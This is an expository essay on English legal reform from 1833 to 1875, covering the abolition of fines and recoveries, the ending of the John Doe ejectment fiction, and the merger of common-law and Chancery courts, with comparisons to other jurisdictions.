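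Few fathers and sons of landed families wanted to sell their land, and the veto mattered more for keeping land than for selling it. In the usual pattern Topham describes, the father persuaded his eldest son, on turning twenty-one, to join him in breaking the entail. They then resettled the land on the father for life, then on the son for life, then on the son's eldest son in tail. This left the son with a life interest in place of an entail that he could one day have turned into outright ownership. The family repeated the process a generation later. Topham observes that this required every father to want the land kept together and every eldest son to obey him.

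A lecture from Harvard's Ames Foundation adds that it also required both father and son to be alive when the son came of age, which was much less common in the eighteenth century than it is now. Some fatherless heirs may have resettled the land anyway under pressure from their mothers or from custom, though the lecture leaves this as a question for further research. Those heirs used a recovery, since resettlement was well established before 1833, and the Act made it cheaper. The Act also preserved the father's bargaining position, because a son who needed money while his father was alive could raise much less on a base fee than on the full value of the land.

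### Married women

One part of the old procedure served a real purpose. A married woman could not transfer her land by an ordinary deed, but she could by a fine. Before accepting the fine, the court's officers had to question her out of her husband's hearing to find out whether she really agreed. Abolishing fines without a replacement would have taken away both her means of selling and her protection against being forced to sell.

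The Act kept both. A wife could now dispose of her land by deed if her husband joined in it and she acknowledged it before a judge, a Master in Chancery or two commissioners (ss. 77 and 79). These examiners had to ask her, "apart from her Husband", whether she understood the deed and consented freely. If she did not, the deed was void as far as she was concerned (s. 80). The examiners signed a memorandum on the deed and a separate certificate. The certificate went to Common Pleas with a sworn statement that it was genuine, and an officer there kept an alphabetical index.

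The arrangements were more convenient than before. The Chief Justice appointed standing commissioners for every county, and the court could send special commissioners to a woman who was ill or abroad. According to Hansard, Peel had asked in April 1831 that none of Campbell's bills create offices that the public would later have to buy out. The Chief Justice could dismiss these commissioners and the officer who kept the index whenever he liked, so none of them had a post to sell.

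It is doubtful how much the private examination protected a wife, since she still had to go home with her husband afterwards and the official form was a formula with blanks for the names. The old examination had the same weakness. Section 91 did help some wives by letting the court dispense with a husband's agreement if, for example, he was insane, in prison, untraceable or living apart from her.

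### Repairing old fines and recoveries

A new method of sale did not protect the thousands of titles that already rested on the old one. Their owners could still lose land, as in the Chancery case of December 1831, where a claimant recovered land because of a flaw in a fine from 1723. Abolition might have increased this risk, because a family that found a mistake in an old recovery could no longer suffer another one to correct it.

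Sections 7 and 8 dealt with clerical errors. If the record of a fine or recovery gave a party's name wrongly, or misdescribed or left out some of the land, and the accompanying deed showed what the parties had intended, the transaction took effect as if there had been no mistake, and nobody had to go to court to amend the record. Section 10 excused late enrolment of one of the preliminary deeds. Section 5 went further and validated past fines and recoveries in courts that had no jurisdiction over the land, and even in courts held without lawful authority.

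Many recoveries could be challenged because a forgotten trustee held the legal title and had not joined in setting up the nominal defendant. Section 11 of the Act saved such a recovery if the person entitled to the rents for at least a lifetime had joined instead, so the agreement of the person who benefited from the land was enough without that of the person who owned it only in name.

These sections are ratification in the strict sense. Families had bought, mortgaged and inherited land for years assuming that the old transactions had worked, and Parliament changed the law to match. This hurt heirs who could have used a flaw in a fine, which was worth a great deal to them. Section 12 protected heirs with a settled stake in the flaw, but not those with only a chance of profiting from it. The Act did not revive a fine or recovery that a court had already reversed or refused to amend. It did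 not apply against a person already in possession of land that the recovery, if valid, would have taken from him, or against a person who had dealt with the land believing that the recovery was bad. Lawsuits already under way continued as if there had been no Act, and if a party died, anyone with a right to carry on the claim had six months to start again.

The Act therefore did not affect the claimant who had succeeded in 1831. An heir with an equally good claim who had never noticed the mistake in his family's papers lost that claim on 28 August 1833, probably without knowing he had it. He had neither controlled the land nor received anything from it, so the Act did not change who controlled or benefited from the land. Still, even this part of the Act took away a legal right without compensation.

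### How far the Act ratified existing practice

Lord Eldon, who had been Lord Chancellor for most of the previous thirty years, was suspicious of the whole programme of land bills. Hansard reports that in July 1832 he advised every landowner in Parliament to take home an eminent lawyer and an able solicitor and find out what the bills would do to his property. Brougham postponed the bills until the next session. He had already meant to postpone the fines and recoveries bill because someone had suggested an important alteration to it.

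A landowner who took Eldon's advice and asked about the Act as passed would have been fairly reassured. Before the Act, the holder of an entail who was in possession could sell the land outright. A son waiting for his inheritance could do so with his father's help, and could cut off his own descendants without it. The Act removed the lawsuits used to do these things, along with their cost, delay and risk of a clerk's mistake. It kept those powers, as well as the father's veto, the base fee and the wife's private examination. It also kept some old restrictions. Section 18 preserved a statute of Henry VIII that stopped certain families from breaking entails on land the Crown had given them.

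The Act also contains new provisions, scattered through it, and some are substantial. Section 32 let the person making a settlement appoint up to three people as protector in place of the father, even if they owned no interest in the land, and provide for successors when they died or resigned. A grandfather who distrusted his son could now give three friends the veto without giving them the legal title. Before the Act, as section 31 implies, he could have achieved something similar by putting the title in trustees for the son's lifetime. If the person making the settlement excluded the father and named nobody else, the Court of Chancery became the protector.

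Under the old law, a father who sold his life interest lost his veto to the buyer. For sales after 1833, section 22 of the Act let him keep it, even if he was bankrupt and no longer received any rent. This moved a real power from buyers and creditors to fathers. Parliament also repealed a statute of Henry VII that had restricted a widow's power to dispose of entailed land that came from her husband, though the restriction remained for existing settlements.

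The most significant loss was probably the five-year bar on outsiders' claims. The Act abolished the fine without giving landowners another way to clear their titles so quickly, and lawyers still regretted this decades later. The bar may be why Wetherell asked in 1831 whether fines might usefully be kept, although Hansard does not give his reason. Campbell had complained that even sixty years' possession of land was not always safe. In exchange for the fine, Parliament set a general limit of twenty years for most claims to land, also in 1833. This helped owners who would never have gone to the trouble of a fine, but those who relied on fines had to wait longer for a secure title.

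On the four questions, the Act ratified the practice of families who held entailed land when it passed. It also made some substantive changes, nearly all of them for people who had not yet made their settlements or sold their interests. That division seems deliberate, because the draftsman repeatedly used the end of 1833, or the passing of the Act, as the line between the old distribution of power and the new. Williams thought the result "quite a model of legislative reform".

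### The entail survives

The Act abolished recoveries but kept the rule that people had used them to evade. After 1833, a landowner could still grant a farm to "A and the heirs of his body", and it would descend through A's family until somebody broke the entail.

Parliament wanted to preserve both the strict rule of the 1285 statute and the well-known way out of it. Families treated entailed land as land that the son could free from the entail with his father's agreement. If he did nothing, the entail governed who inherited. Repealing the statute would have been much simpler than writing ninety-three sections to replace the means of getting round it, but if repeal had turned the son's entail into outright ownership, the father would have lost his veto and the cousin his chance of inheriting. Simply prohibiting recoveries would have brought back the rule of 1285 at full strength and made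 most entailed estates unsaleable.

The rule still had some effect. A son who died under twenty-one could not have broken the entail, and an adult who tried to leave the land to a friend by will failed. In both cases the land went to the next heir. Otherwise, as Topham says, nobody could tie up land in a family for ever, because each new holder could free it by deed once he was of age and in possession.

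The law of property legislation of 1925 turned the entail into an interest that could exist only under a trust. Legislation of 1924 and 1925 also removed much of the 1833 Act that had served its purpose. The version of the *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833* in force in February 1991 no longer contains the ban on fines and recoveries, the repairs to old records or the special rules about who would have set up the nominal defendant. It also omits, subject to a saving, the power to appoint protectors, which was the chief provision that Parliament had invented. It keeps the son's power to sell, the father's position as protector and the base fee, all of which Parliament had copied from the staged lawsuit.

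In England and Wales, the Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996 stopped people from creating new entails. If someone tries, the person who would have held the entail gets the property outright. The Act left existing entails alone, and their holders can still break them under the 1833 Act. Ireland went further in 2009 and converted existing entails into full ownership, though the father's veto still had some effect. The statutory text on legalguide.ie's *Redundant Legal Interests* converts a base fee "provided the protectorship has ended", but it also converts one that arose because nobody enrolled the deed.

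## Removing false statements from lawsuits: the procedure Acts of 1832 to 1852

Most false statements in ordinary lawsuits, unlike the common recovery, needed no replacement. A plaintiff who no longer had to say that he owed the Crown money, or that he had lost his goods, could still sue for the debt or the goods. Parliament removed these statements in three main steps, in 1832, 1833 and 1852. The last step also ended the most elaborate of them, the story of an imaginary tenant's eviction that began almost every lawsuit over land.

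### One writ, and the end of the old land actions

The Uniformity of Process Act of 1832 replaced the old writs for personal actions with a standard one, which left out the invented trespasses and Crown debts that plaintiffs had used to bring private disputes into King's Bench and the Exchequer. After the Act, a creditor in King's Bench could still claim the same sum from the same debtor before the same judges. But the plaintiff still had to name one of the known forms of action in the writ, as Maitland explains, so he could lose by naming the wrong one.

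The next year, section 36 of the Real Property Limitation Act abolished nearly all actions for land. It took effect after 31 December 1834, so anyone who still needed one of these actions had about seventeen months to use it. Parliament kept the two widow's actions because a widow had no particular piece of land to recover by ejectment until someone had marked out her share of her husband's land.

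The old actions were rare, but they could still do harm. One was the writ of right, an ancient action that had allowed trial by battle until 1819. A claimant could bring it after the time limit for the ordinary actions had passed. According to Hansard, a member of the Commons complained in February 1827 that this kept landowners' titles in jeopardy for many years. He was arguing for his own bill and had reason to make the danger sound serious. Still, a buyer who learned of an old rival claim would have worried about it even if nobody in the county had brought a writ of right for decades.

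Section 36 therefore changed the substance of the law as well as the list of actions, though the change of substance affected few people. Together with the new twenty-year limit on most claims to land, it took away the last chance that people with very old claims had and gave occupiers a safer title. For everyone else, ejectment remained available, and it kept all its fictions.

### What the commissioners of 1851 wanted

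The *Common Law Procedure Act 1852* came from a royal commission on the common-law courts, which first reported in 1851. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Truro, presented the Bill in February 1852. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that it was based entirely on the commissioners' report and would remove the consequences of "merely technical objections" and cut delay. Lord Campbell, the John Campbell of the fines and recoveries bill, was pleased that the commissioners had not gone too far. He called them wise men who had rejected the idea that legal proceedings could lose their technical character entirely.

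However, they had gone further than the Lords would accept. They wanted to abolish the forms of action, because a plaintiff with a good claim could lose by choosing the wrong one. Hansard records two examples that James Whiteside, the Solicitor General for Ireland, gave the Commons in November 1852. In the first, a man at a fair threw a lighted squib, a small firework, which landed on some gingerbread. Somebody else picked it up and threw it on, and it put out a third man's eye. The injured man sued the first thrower for trespass and won damages from the jury, but the judges then had to decide whether he should have brought a different action, trespass on the case, because the squib had touched the gingerbread first. William Blackstone argued that he should get nothing, but this view did not prevail. In the second, an Irish priest broke his leg when he jumped from a runaway stagecoach to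 save his life. His lawyer brought the claim as trespass, and the priest lost because nobody had struck him.

The commissioners also wanted to end "special demurrers", objections to the form of a pleading rather than its substance. According to Hansard, one member told the Commons in June 1852 that lawyers and the public considered them mere verbal quibbles, and that the commissioners agreed.

A select committee of the Lords considered letting each party state his case in his own words, but decided against it. In a May 1852 speech recorded in Hansard, Lord Lyndhurst said that careless or ignorant parties would make mistakes and include a lot of unnecessary material, which the other side would then have to ask a judge to strike out. The committee had therefore kept the ancient forms but removed "every word that was unnecessary".

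This was a reasonable worry about long-winded pleadings, but it did not address the case of the priest, who had lost because of the name of his action. In the Commons, Alexander Cockburn, one of the commissioners by the time of their last report, said he thought all forms of action unnecessary. But he would not risk the Bill by trying to restore the clause, because Lord Denman, a former Lord Chief Justice, had promised a separate bill on the subject for the next session. The Commons did remove what the Lords had left of special demurrers.

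Section 3 of the Act resulted from this compromise. Plaintiffs could leave the form of action out of the writ, but lawyers still had to think in terms of one when they drafted the claim that followed. Maitland thought this change too slight, but the Lords had intended it to be limited.

### Deleting the false statements

Section 49 of the *Common Law Procedure Act 1852* required pleaders to omit certain statements. Some were false, and others were merely useless, such as the exact time or value of something when neither mattered.

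The clearest example of a false statement is the "losing and finding" in trover, the action an owner brought against someone who had wrongly kept or disposed of his goods. Suppose a carter refused to return a horse that its owner had lent him. The owner would plead that he had accidentally lost the horse and that the carter had found it and converted it to his own use. The carter could not defend himself by proving that nobody had lost the horse. He could argue that the horse was his or that he had not kept it wrongfully, and the jury decided that question. After 1852 the owner left out the losing and finding, and the jury decided the same question as before.

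The same section also removed a fiction from claims for debt. Creditors often alleged a promise to pay that the debtor had never made, because the action they used was originally for broken promises. Courts assumed the promise once the creditor proved the debt. After the change, creditors only had to state the debt, without alleging a promise.

These deletions left both sides with the claims and defences they had before, but other parts of the Act changed their positions. Section 222 of the *Common Law Procedure Act 1852* let judges correct any mistake in a civil case and required them to make the corrections needed to decide "the real Question in controversy". A defendant could no longer count on escaping because of his opponent's slip. Section 21 allowed a plaintiff who had used the wrong one of the Act's own writs to have it amended without paying costs.

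Creditors gained more from the new rules for undefended cases. A creditor claiming a fixed sum could write the details on the writ. If the debtor received the writ and did not respond, the creditor could obtain final judgment at once and enforce it from eight days after the deadline for responding. The debtor could still ask to defend, but he had to explain on oath why he had missed the deadline and show that he had a real defence. Lyndhurst said that defendants contested no more than one action in fifty and that the costs of the rest would now never exceed £3. These rules probably mattered far more than the end of the fictions to most people who dealt with the courts.

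### A land dispute before 1852

Ejectment began as a remedy for tenants. As The National Archives' *Court of Common Pleas* explains, a tenant wrongly put off his land could at first get only damages. A decision of 1499–1500 allowed him to recover the rest of his lease as well, which made ejectment quicker and better than the actions available to outright owners. From about 1570 owners used it too. An owner leased the land to a friend, the friend went onto it, and the occupier threw him out. The friend then sued, and the court had to decide whether his lease was valid, which depended on whether the owner had any right to grant it.

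At first, a friend of the claimant actually went onto the land. But judges preferred ejectment to the older actions and stopped letting occupiers dispute the friend's entry or eviction. Lawyers then no longer needed a real friend and used invented people, with names such as John Goodright and Thomas Notitle, before settling on John Doe as the plaintiff and Richard Roe as the man who had supposedly evicted him.

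Suppose that in 1850 William Budd is living on a farm that Anne Carter says her uncle left her in his will. Budd says the uncle had already sold it to him. Carter's lawyer fills in a printed form stating that Carter leased the farm to John Doe, that Doe moved in, and that Richard Roe threw him out. There is no lease, and neither man exists. On paper, Doe is suing Roe, so neither Carter nor Budd is yet a party to the lawsuit over the farm.

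Someone then delivers a copy to Budd or his wife, reads it over if possible, and swears to having done so. The document ends with a letter from Roe. In the version that the legislature of Canada prescribed in 1850, Roe explains that he is "sued in this action as a casual ejector only" and has no claim to the land. He advises the occupier to appear in court and replace him as defendant, or else lose possession. The letter closes with "Yours, &c." and Roe's name.

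If Budd ignores the letter, the court gives judgment against Roe, and Budd loses the farm. If he goes to court, he has to agree to a "consent rule", a standard order that makes him the defendant on condition that he pleads not guilty and admits the lease, Doe's entry and the eviction, which lawyers called "lease, entry, and ouster". He can then win only by attacking Carter's title, because she had no right to lease the farm to Doe if she did not own it. The jury therefore has to decide whether the uncle's farm went to Carter under the will or to Budd by the sale.

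The case would appear in the law reports as *Doe d. Carter v. Budd*. The "d." stands for "on the demise of", meaning that Doe's supposed lease came from Carter. The textbook chapter *Actions For The Recovery Of Land* points out that owners brought all the real cases with names such as *Doe d. Strode v. Seaton* in this way.

### The same dispute after 1852

From 24 October 1852, Carter could begin with a writ addressed to Budd by name and to anyone else entitled to defend possession of the farm. Under sections 168 and 169, the writ had to describe the farm, name Carter as the claimant, order Budd to appear within sixteen days, and warn him that he would be turned out if he did not.

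Neither side then had to file further pleadings. Under section 180, the question at the trial was whether the writ's statement of the claimant's title was "true or false". In this case, that again meant deciding between the will and the sale. If Carter won, section 207 gave the judgment the same effect as a judgment in the old action.

The draftsman deliberately kept other parts of the old practice. Claimants served the new writ in the same way as the old papers, unless a judge ordered otherwise. A landlord who came to court to defend his tenant's possession could use any defence previously available to landlords, "and no other". If Budd responded to the writ but did not come to the trial, Carter won without proving her title, as before. Section 221 required the courts to use their existing powers to ensure that only the title was tried, with one exception.

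The exception concerned people who owned land together. If Carter and Budd had inherited the farm jointly, Budd had a right to live there, and Carter could complain only if Budd had actually kept her out. An invented eviction would have settled the one thing they disagreed about, so the Act required the jury to decide whether a real eviction had taken place. This was not new either. The judges had allowed the false story only where its truth made no difference, and section 221 described the jury requirement as part of the courts' existing practice.

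Judged by the four questions, the new ejectment is almost pure ratification. Both before and after the Act, the person with the better title could recover the land by proving that title to a jury. The Act removed Doe, Roe, the lease and the consent rule, but kept the trial, the defences and the effect of the judgment. Its main addition was a document from which the occupier could learn who was suing him and why.

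### A judge's defence of Doe and Roe

Some lawyers thought this change was unnecessary. In *Den on the Demise of Adderton & al. vs. Matthias Melchor* (1849), Pearson, a judge of the North Carolina Supreme Court, praised the fiction as an "enduring monument" to the wisdom of earlier lawyers. "Den" was another name for Doe. Pearson admitted that people who did not know Doe and Roe well often abused them, but said that they were favourites with those who did.

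Pearson was fond of the fiction, but he also argued that it saved expense and, in the old phrase, did wrong to no one. Before the fiction, an owner had to go onto the land and grant a real lease, which took time and money and proved nothing about the title. The courts spared him the trouble by requiring the occupier to admit that he had done both. Pearson said the occupier could not complain, because he was admitting only things that the owner "might easily have done".

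The case itself tested this argument. The suit began in 1848, and the people claiming the land based part of their case on imaginary leases dated 1796 from John Carson, Thomas Carson and William Moore, who had all died by 1810. The claimants said their own title came from these men, and their lawyer admitted that using the dead men's names was an "experiment".

Pearson held that it could not succeed. A living owner could have granted a lease before suing, but a dead man could not, so the court would be making the occupier admit something impossible. Chief Justice Ruffin added the practical objection that if the claimants could win the land on leases from dead men, the occupier could immediately win it back on leases from the same dead men, and the two sides could go on evicting each other. If the claimants had inherited the dead men's title, they could sue in their own names, and if they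 had not, they had no right to use the dead men's names.

The judgment supports Pearson's claim that the fiction did no wrong, at least when judges were careful to let it replace a formality but not create a title. The English rule about joint owners also supports it. If the fiction had regularly given land to the wrong people, Parliament could not have removed it in 1852 while leaving the effect of the judgment unchanged.

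Pearson's argument about expense is much weaker. He compared the imaginary lease with a real one, and it was certainly cheaper. But if a real lease was a waste of money because it had nothing to do with the title, the same was true of an imaginary one, and the courts could have dispensed with both. The imaginary lease had its own costs, as in the case before him, where the parties had argued in two courts about who could grant a lease that everybody knew did not exist. A writ naming the living claimants would have avoided that dispute.

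He also ignored the occupier's position when the papers arrived. A farmer who received a letter from a stranger called Richard Roe, advising him to go to court over Roe's dispute with another stranger, might reasonably have thought it had nothing to do with him, but he lost his home if he did nothing. The elaborate rules about delivering the papers and reading them aloud probably reduced this danger, but the plain writ reduced it more.

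### When other places dropped the fiction

New York, Ireland, North Carolina and Upper Canada (now southern Ontario) all inherited ejectment from English law. In his judgment, Pearson credited the fictitious version to Chief Justice Rolle, nearly two centuries earlier. Lawyers in all four places had therefore known for generations that the real question was who had title, but their legislatures abandoned the fiction at very different times.

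| Place | Year the law changed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1830 | Revised Statutes |
| Upper Canada | 1851 | An Act on ejectment alone |
| England and Wales | 1852 | *Common Law Procedure Act 1852* |
| Ireland | 1853 | *Common Law Procedure Amendment Act (Ireland) 1853* |
| North Carolina | 1868 | State constitution and code of procedure |

New York dropped the invented names and the invented lease when it revised all its statutes, and it abolished the forms of action themselves in its 1848 code of procedure. The code came from the state's Commissioners on Practice and Pleadings, whose first report included a draft Act to "simplify and abridge" procedure. North Carolina kept Doe and Roe until after the Civil War, when it adopted a new constitution and abolished the forms of action at the same time. It dropped the fiction thirty-eight years after New York, although nothing suggests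 that juries in the two states had been deciding different questions.

Ireland followed England closely because the same Parliament made its laws. Joseph Napier, the Attorney General for Ireland, promised an Irish measure on the day the English Bill finished its committee stage in the Commons. Whiteside introduced it in November with 274 clauses and named New York's code as one of its models. It abolished more than the English Act had. According to the Irish Statute Book, section 5 made it sufficient to state a claim "good in Substance", without using any of the old forms, and under section 194, ejectment began with a writ to the tenant in possession. A speaker in Hansard's *Courts Of Common Law (Ireland) Bill* (1853) expected the cost of an undefended judgment to fall from £12 to £4.

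Whiteside also borrowed an idea from New York for dealing with ordinary lies, which abolishing fictions did not address. A man sued on a bond could plead that he had never given it, that he had paid it on the day, that he had paid it later, and that the creditor had released him from it. The creditor could disprove each of these claims, so none was a legal fiction, but doing so cost money. Whiteside proposed that each side swear that it believed its own pleadings. He quoted at length the New York commissioners, who had argued that courts should be "schools of morals" and that a party's oath was the best available test of what he believed.

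Colonial legislatures copied English reforms at their own pace. Several reused the title of the Real Property Limitation Act of 1833. New Brunswick passed *An Act for the limitation of actions and suits*, in the British North America Legislative Database, in March 1836. New South Wales adopted the English Act whole from August 1837, in the text published by NSW Legislation. Newfoundland's version, *An Act for the Limitation of Actions and Suits*, in the same database as New Brunswick's, dates from April 1850. New Brunswick did not abolish its "Bill of York" until 1858, by *An Act to amend the Practice of the Law*. The bill's name suggests that it was a local version of the bill of Middlesex, which England had given up in 1832.

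Lawyers in these places read each other's statutes and legislatures copied them, so the dates cannot show exactly what caused each reform. They do show that a fiction could survive for decades after everyone had settled the underlying question, and that it often ended when a legislature was already rewriting procedure for other reasons. Even then, success could depend on politics. The English Bill of 1852 had to survive a change of government and a delay in the Lords committee while Lord Truro was ill.

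Upper Canada is the closest comparison, because the same legislature dealt with ejectment twice in just over a year. *An Act to alter and amend the practice and proceedings*, passed in August 1850 and available in the British North America Legislative Database, cited the delay, inconvenience and "useless expense" of ejectment. To reduce these, it let people file their papers in the county where the land lay instead of sending them to Toronto. It kept the fiction, required court officials to supply blank consent rules, and printed the letter from Richard Roe as an official form.

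On 30 August 1851 the legislature repealed that Act and replaced it with *An Act to alter and settle the mode of proceeding*, which began by declaring it expedient to "abolish all fictions of law in actions of Ejectment". The new Act introduced a plain writ from January 1852, almost ten months before England did. It also let any successful claimant recover damages for the lost use of the land in the same trial. The English Act allowed this only when a landlord sued a tenant.

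The Canadian Act defined the question for the jury in almost the same words that the English Act used the next year. One draftsman may have copied the other, or both may have worked from the English commissioners' report. A ready-made draft would help explain why the legislature abolished a fiction in 1851 after printing an official form for it in 1850. Juries in Upper Canada had been deciding who had title to the land all along.

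## Merging the courts: the Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875

After 1852, Anne Carter could sue William Budd for her uncle's farm without inventing a tenant, but only if the will had made her the owner at common law. If her uncle had left the farm to a trustee for her benefit, the trustee would have been the legal owner, and the common-law judges would have ignored her claim. She would have had to go to the Court of Chancery, which enforced trusts as part of equity. The Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875 merged the two kinds of court.

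The Judicature Acts are the hardest of the abolishing Acts to describe as ratifying statutes. When Parliament replaced the recovery, landowners had been selling entailed land for centuries, and when it dropped the fictitious John Doe, juries had long been deciding who owned land. But in 1873 the common-law courts and Chancery still had separate judges, barristers and procedures, and still gave contradictory answers to the same dispute. The best argument for calling the Acts ratification is that Chancery's answer already prevailed when the two conflicted.

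### Two courts with different answers

A common-law court decided whether the defendant owed the plaintiff money, goods or land. A jury normally settled the facts, and the usual remedy was money. A Chancery judge normally sat without a jury, brought everyone with an interest in the matter before the court, and could order a person to do something or stop doing it. Often the two courts offered different remedies. If a seller backed out of a sale of land, a common-law court gave the buyer damages, while Chancery could make the seller go through with the sale.

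The common law courts and Chancery sometimes contradicted each other. Lobban, in *What did the makers of the Judicature Acts understand by ‘fusion’?*, gives the example of a landowner who held an estate for life "without impeachment of waste", so he was not liable for lasting damage to the property. The common law let him do as he liked, but Chancery would stop him if he used this right unfairly, for example by pulling down the family mansion.

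Chancery used injunctions to restrain people from using their common-law rights unfairly. It could order a plaintiff to drop his suit or a winning party not to enforce a judgment, and it could imprison anyone who disobeyed, but it did not reverse the judgment itself. Lord Romilly, a senior Chancery judge, called equity "a personal interference with persons having legal rights". A defendant with a good equitable answer to a common-law claim therefore often had to start a second lawsuit to stop the first.

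Plaintiffs also risked choosing the wrong court. Some learned from the House of Lords that they should have sued at common law, but by then it was too late. One lawyer told a professional meeting in 1865 that he had seen the ablest barristers from both sides confess "with blank looks" that they did not know which court to use.

### Powers that judges hardly used

Parliament first tried to solve the problem by giving each court some of the other's powers. The Common Law Procedure Act of 1854 let common-law courts hear equitable defences and grant some injunctions. Cairns's Act of 1858 let Chancery award damages and use juries.

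The judges made little use of these powers. Common-law judges accepted an equitable defence only if Chancery would have stopped the plaintiff's suit permanently and without conditions. They did this because Chancery often helped a defendant only if he did something in return, and a common-law court that had dismissed the claim could not make him do it. This ruled out many defences, so defendants kept going to Chancery. Chancery judges, meanwhile, rarely used juries.

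A government bill of 1860 was meant to remove the difficulty by letting common-law judges impose and enforce conditions. Romilly and three other Chancery judges objected that the common-law courts lacked the right procedures for equitable questions. Lord St Leonards, who as Edward Sugden had written the reply to Humphreys in 1826, complained that the bill would hand the common-law courts a great deal of equity business. Parliament passed only a small part of the bill, which let common-law courts relieve tenants who were about to forfeit their leases.

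In 1854 and 1858 Parliament changed the law first and the judges mostly carried on as before, the reverse of what had happened with the common recovery. The Judicature Acts had less settled practice to ratify than the earlier statutes suggest.

### The 1869 report and the bill of 1870

The government appointed a Judicature Commission in September 1867, after a speech in the Commons by the barrister Sir Roundell Palmer. An online history by UK Parliament attributes the demand for reform to industrial, commercial and financial interests, whose disputes often needed more than one court. After the finance house Overend Gurney failed, for example, the liability of the same group of share dealers came before both the common-law and the Chancery appeal courts.

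The commissioners reported in March 1869 that sharing powers between the courts was "not a sufficient or adequate remedy". Common-law procedure was so unsuitable for complicated disputes that parties often had to pay for private arbitration. The commissioners recommended a single court with all the powers of the old ones, so that nobody could lose a case by starting it in the wrong court. To ease the change, the old courts would continue temporarily as divisions of the new one.

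In 1870 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Hatherley, introduced a bill that, as amended, provided that equity should "control and modify" the common law. The *Solicitors' Journal* thought this a modest change, since equity had always prevailed in the end, at some cost to the parties, and would now do so in one court.

Romilly thought the clause could destroy equity. A court can order a trustee to use property for someone else, for example, only if the trustee is its legal owner. If the bill abolished legal rights wherever equity interfered with them, equity would have nothing left to control. He wanted Parliament to write a code instead. Chief Justice Cockburn also wanted a careful comparison of the two sets of rules, although his main objections were to other parts of the bill. His pamphlet against the bill did much to defeat it.

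### One court, two sets of rules

Palmer became Lord Chancellor in 1872, as Lord Selborne, and consulted the judges before introducing his own bill, which became the *Supreme Court of Judicature Act 1873*. Parliament postponed the Act's start by a year, to November 1875, and in the meantime amended it through the Act of 1875, which also contained detailed rules of procedure.

Section 3 united Chancery, the three common-law courts and several specialised courts. Most of their work went to a new High Court, whose judges all had equal powers, with a Court of Appeal above it. Section 24 required every judge to give effect to any equitable claim or defence and, subject to that, to all existing legal rights. This answered Romilly's objection, because the trustee remained the legal owner but the judge made him respect the trust. One branch of the court could no longer stop a case in another, and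 anything that would have justified an injunction against a suit became a defence within it.

Section 25 settled ten particular conflicts between the old courts. Its eleventh subsection, which Selborne added after Cockburn suggested something similar, provided that in any other conflict "the rules of Equity shall prevail".

The new rules also changed how the parties stated their cases. Common-law pleadings could be so general that they hid the real dispute. In a famous Irish case about the price of goods, the only question for the jury was whether a man and a woman were married. In an English court of the early 1870s, the plaintiff would have pleaded only that he had sold the goods, and the defendant that he had never owed the money. Chancery pleadings, by contrast, were often very long. From 1875 both sides had to set out the facts briefly, and each was taken to admit whatever it did not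 deny. A defendant could also bring his own claims against the plaintiff in the same case, and sometimes against other people.

### Walsh v Lonsdale

A case from 1882 shows the difference a single court could make. Lonsdale had agreed to let a mill to Walsh for seven years, with a year's rent payable in advance on demand. They never signed the deed that a lease of that length required, but Walsh moved in and paid rent in arrears. Lonsdale later demanded the year's rent. When Walsh did not pay, Lonsdale seized his goods, as landlords could for unpaid rent. Walsh sued for damages.

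Without a deed, Walsh was at common law only a tenant from year to year, who owed his rent in arrears, so under that law no rent was due and the seizure was wrongful. But Chancery would have enforced the agreement, and it treated the parties to an enforceable agreement as if they had already carried it out. On that view, Walsh held the mill on the agreed terms and owed the money.

Before 1875 Walsh could have sued in a common-law court, and Lonsdale would probably have had to ask Chancery to stop him. An equitable defence under the 1854 Act might have failed, because Chancery would have expected Lonsdale to grant the lease in return, and common-law judges said they could not enforce that kind of condition. According to ICLR's *Walsh v. Lonsdale*, the case went first to Mr Justice Fry and had reached the Court of Appeal by the end of March 1882. Sir George Jessel, the presiding judge, held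 that Walsh could not complain if Lonsdale used the rights a formal lease would have given him.

Jessel's decision for Lonsdale may have done more than ratify existing law. Lonsdale could probably have won before 1875 by going to two courts, but he had seized the goods before any court had ordered anyone to sign a lease, and seizing goods for rent was a common-law right that depended on a common-law tenancy. Legal scholars still disagree about whether Jessel was applying established equitable principles or giving landlords something new.

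### What stayed separate

The High Court had five divisions, which at first closely resembled the old courts. Cases about trusts, partnerships, mortgages and the estates of the dead went to the Chancery Division, and the three common-law divisions kept the names and chief judges of Queen's Bench, Common Pleas and Exchequer. A plaintiff who chose the wrong division no longer lost his case, because the court could transfer it.

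The Acts also kept the distinction between legal and equitable ownership. The Spectator's *Lord Selborne on the Courts*, published in February 1873, explained that Selborne thought the distinction useful, especially for trusts, and so did not intend to "fuse" law and equity. If Anne Carter's uncle had left the farm to a trustee for her, she could now ask any division to enforce the trust, but the trustee would still be the farm's legal owner.

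The courts that became the three common-law divisions had long done much the same work. Section 32 let the government merge the divisions by an order that either House of Parliament could block. After the Chief Baron of the Exchequer and Chief Justice Cockburn both died in the autumn of 1880, an order of 16 December merged the three divisions into one, called Queen's Bench.

In a February 1881 debate recorded in Hansard, H. H. Fowler admitted that there was no need for three divisions but argued for keeping the chief judgeships of Common Pleas and the Exchequer because their ancient titles attracted the best barristers to the bench. He answered the objection that a chief judge should not outlive his court by pointing out that the Chancellor of the Exchequer's title no longer described his work either. Lord Denman made a last attempt in the Lords, also recorded in Hansard, but the order took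 effect. On 1 April, Hansard reports, Lord Chancellor Selborne told the Lords that the courts had never been freer from arrears since the change, though he was not a neutral judge of his own reform.

### Did the Acts merge the rules?

Even the government's lawyers disagreed about whether law and equity would merge. Jessel, then Solicitor General, told the Commons in 1873 that the Chancery Division was a temporary arrangement and that the two would merge as judges learned each other's doctrines. Sir John Coleridge, the Attorney General, spoke after him in the same debate and said that no Act of Parliament could destroy the distinction. He said the aim was for law and equity to be "concurrently administered".

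Selborne's treatment of false statements supports Coleridge. Chancery would cancel a contract made because of an untrue statement, even an honest one, but common-law courts awarded damages only if the speaker had committed fraud or promised that the statement was true. Selborne's bill originally allowed damages in some cases without proof that the speaker knew the statement was false. Lord Justice Mellish objected that people bargaining over goods should be able to talk freely, and that a buyer who wanted a guarantee should put one in the contract. The clause did not become law, and in *Derry v Peek* (1889) the House of Lords confirmed that cancellation and damages still had different rules.

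Judges did not mix as much as Jessel had hoped. Chancery barristers had feared that the more numerous common-law judges would swamp equity, and Lord Cairns compared the merger to melting four parts of gold with fifteen of silver. But Lobban reports that within a decade each division was again recruiting its judges from its own side of the profession. Getzler, in *Chancery Reform and Law Reform*, thinks that lawyers whose income and standing depended on a separate speciality helped the old division survive "in a new guise".

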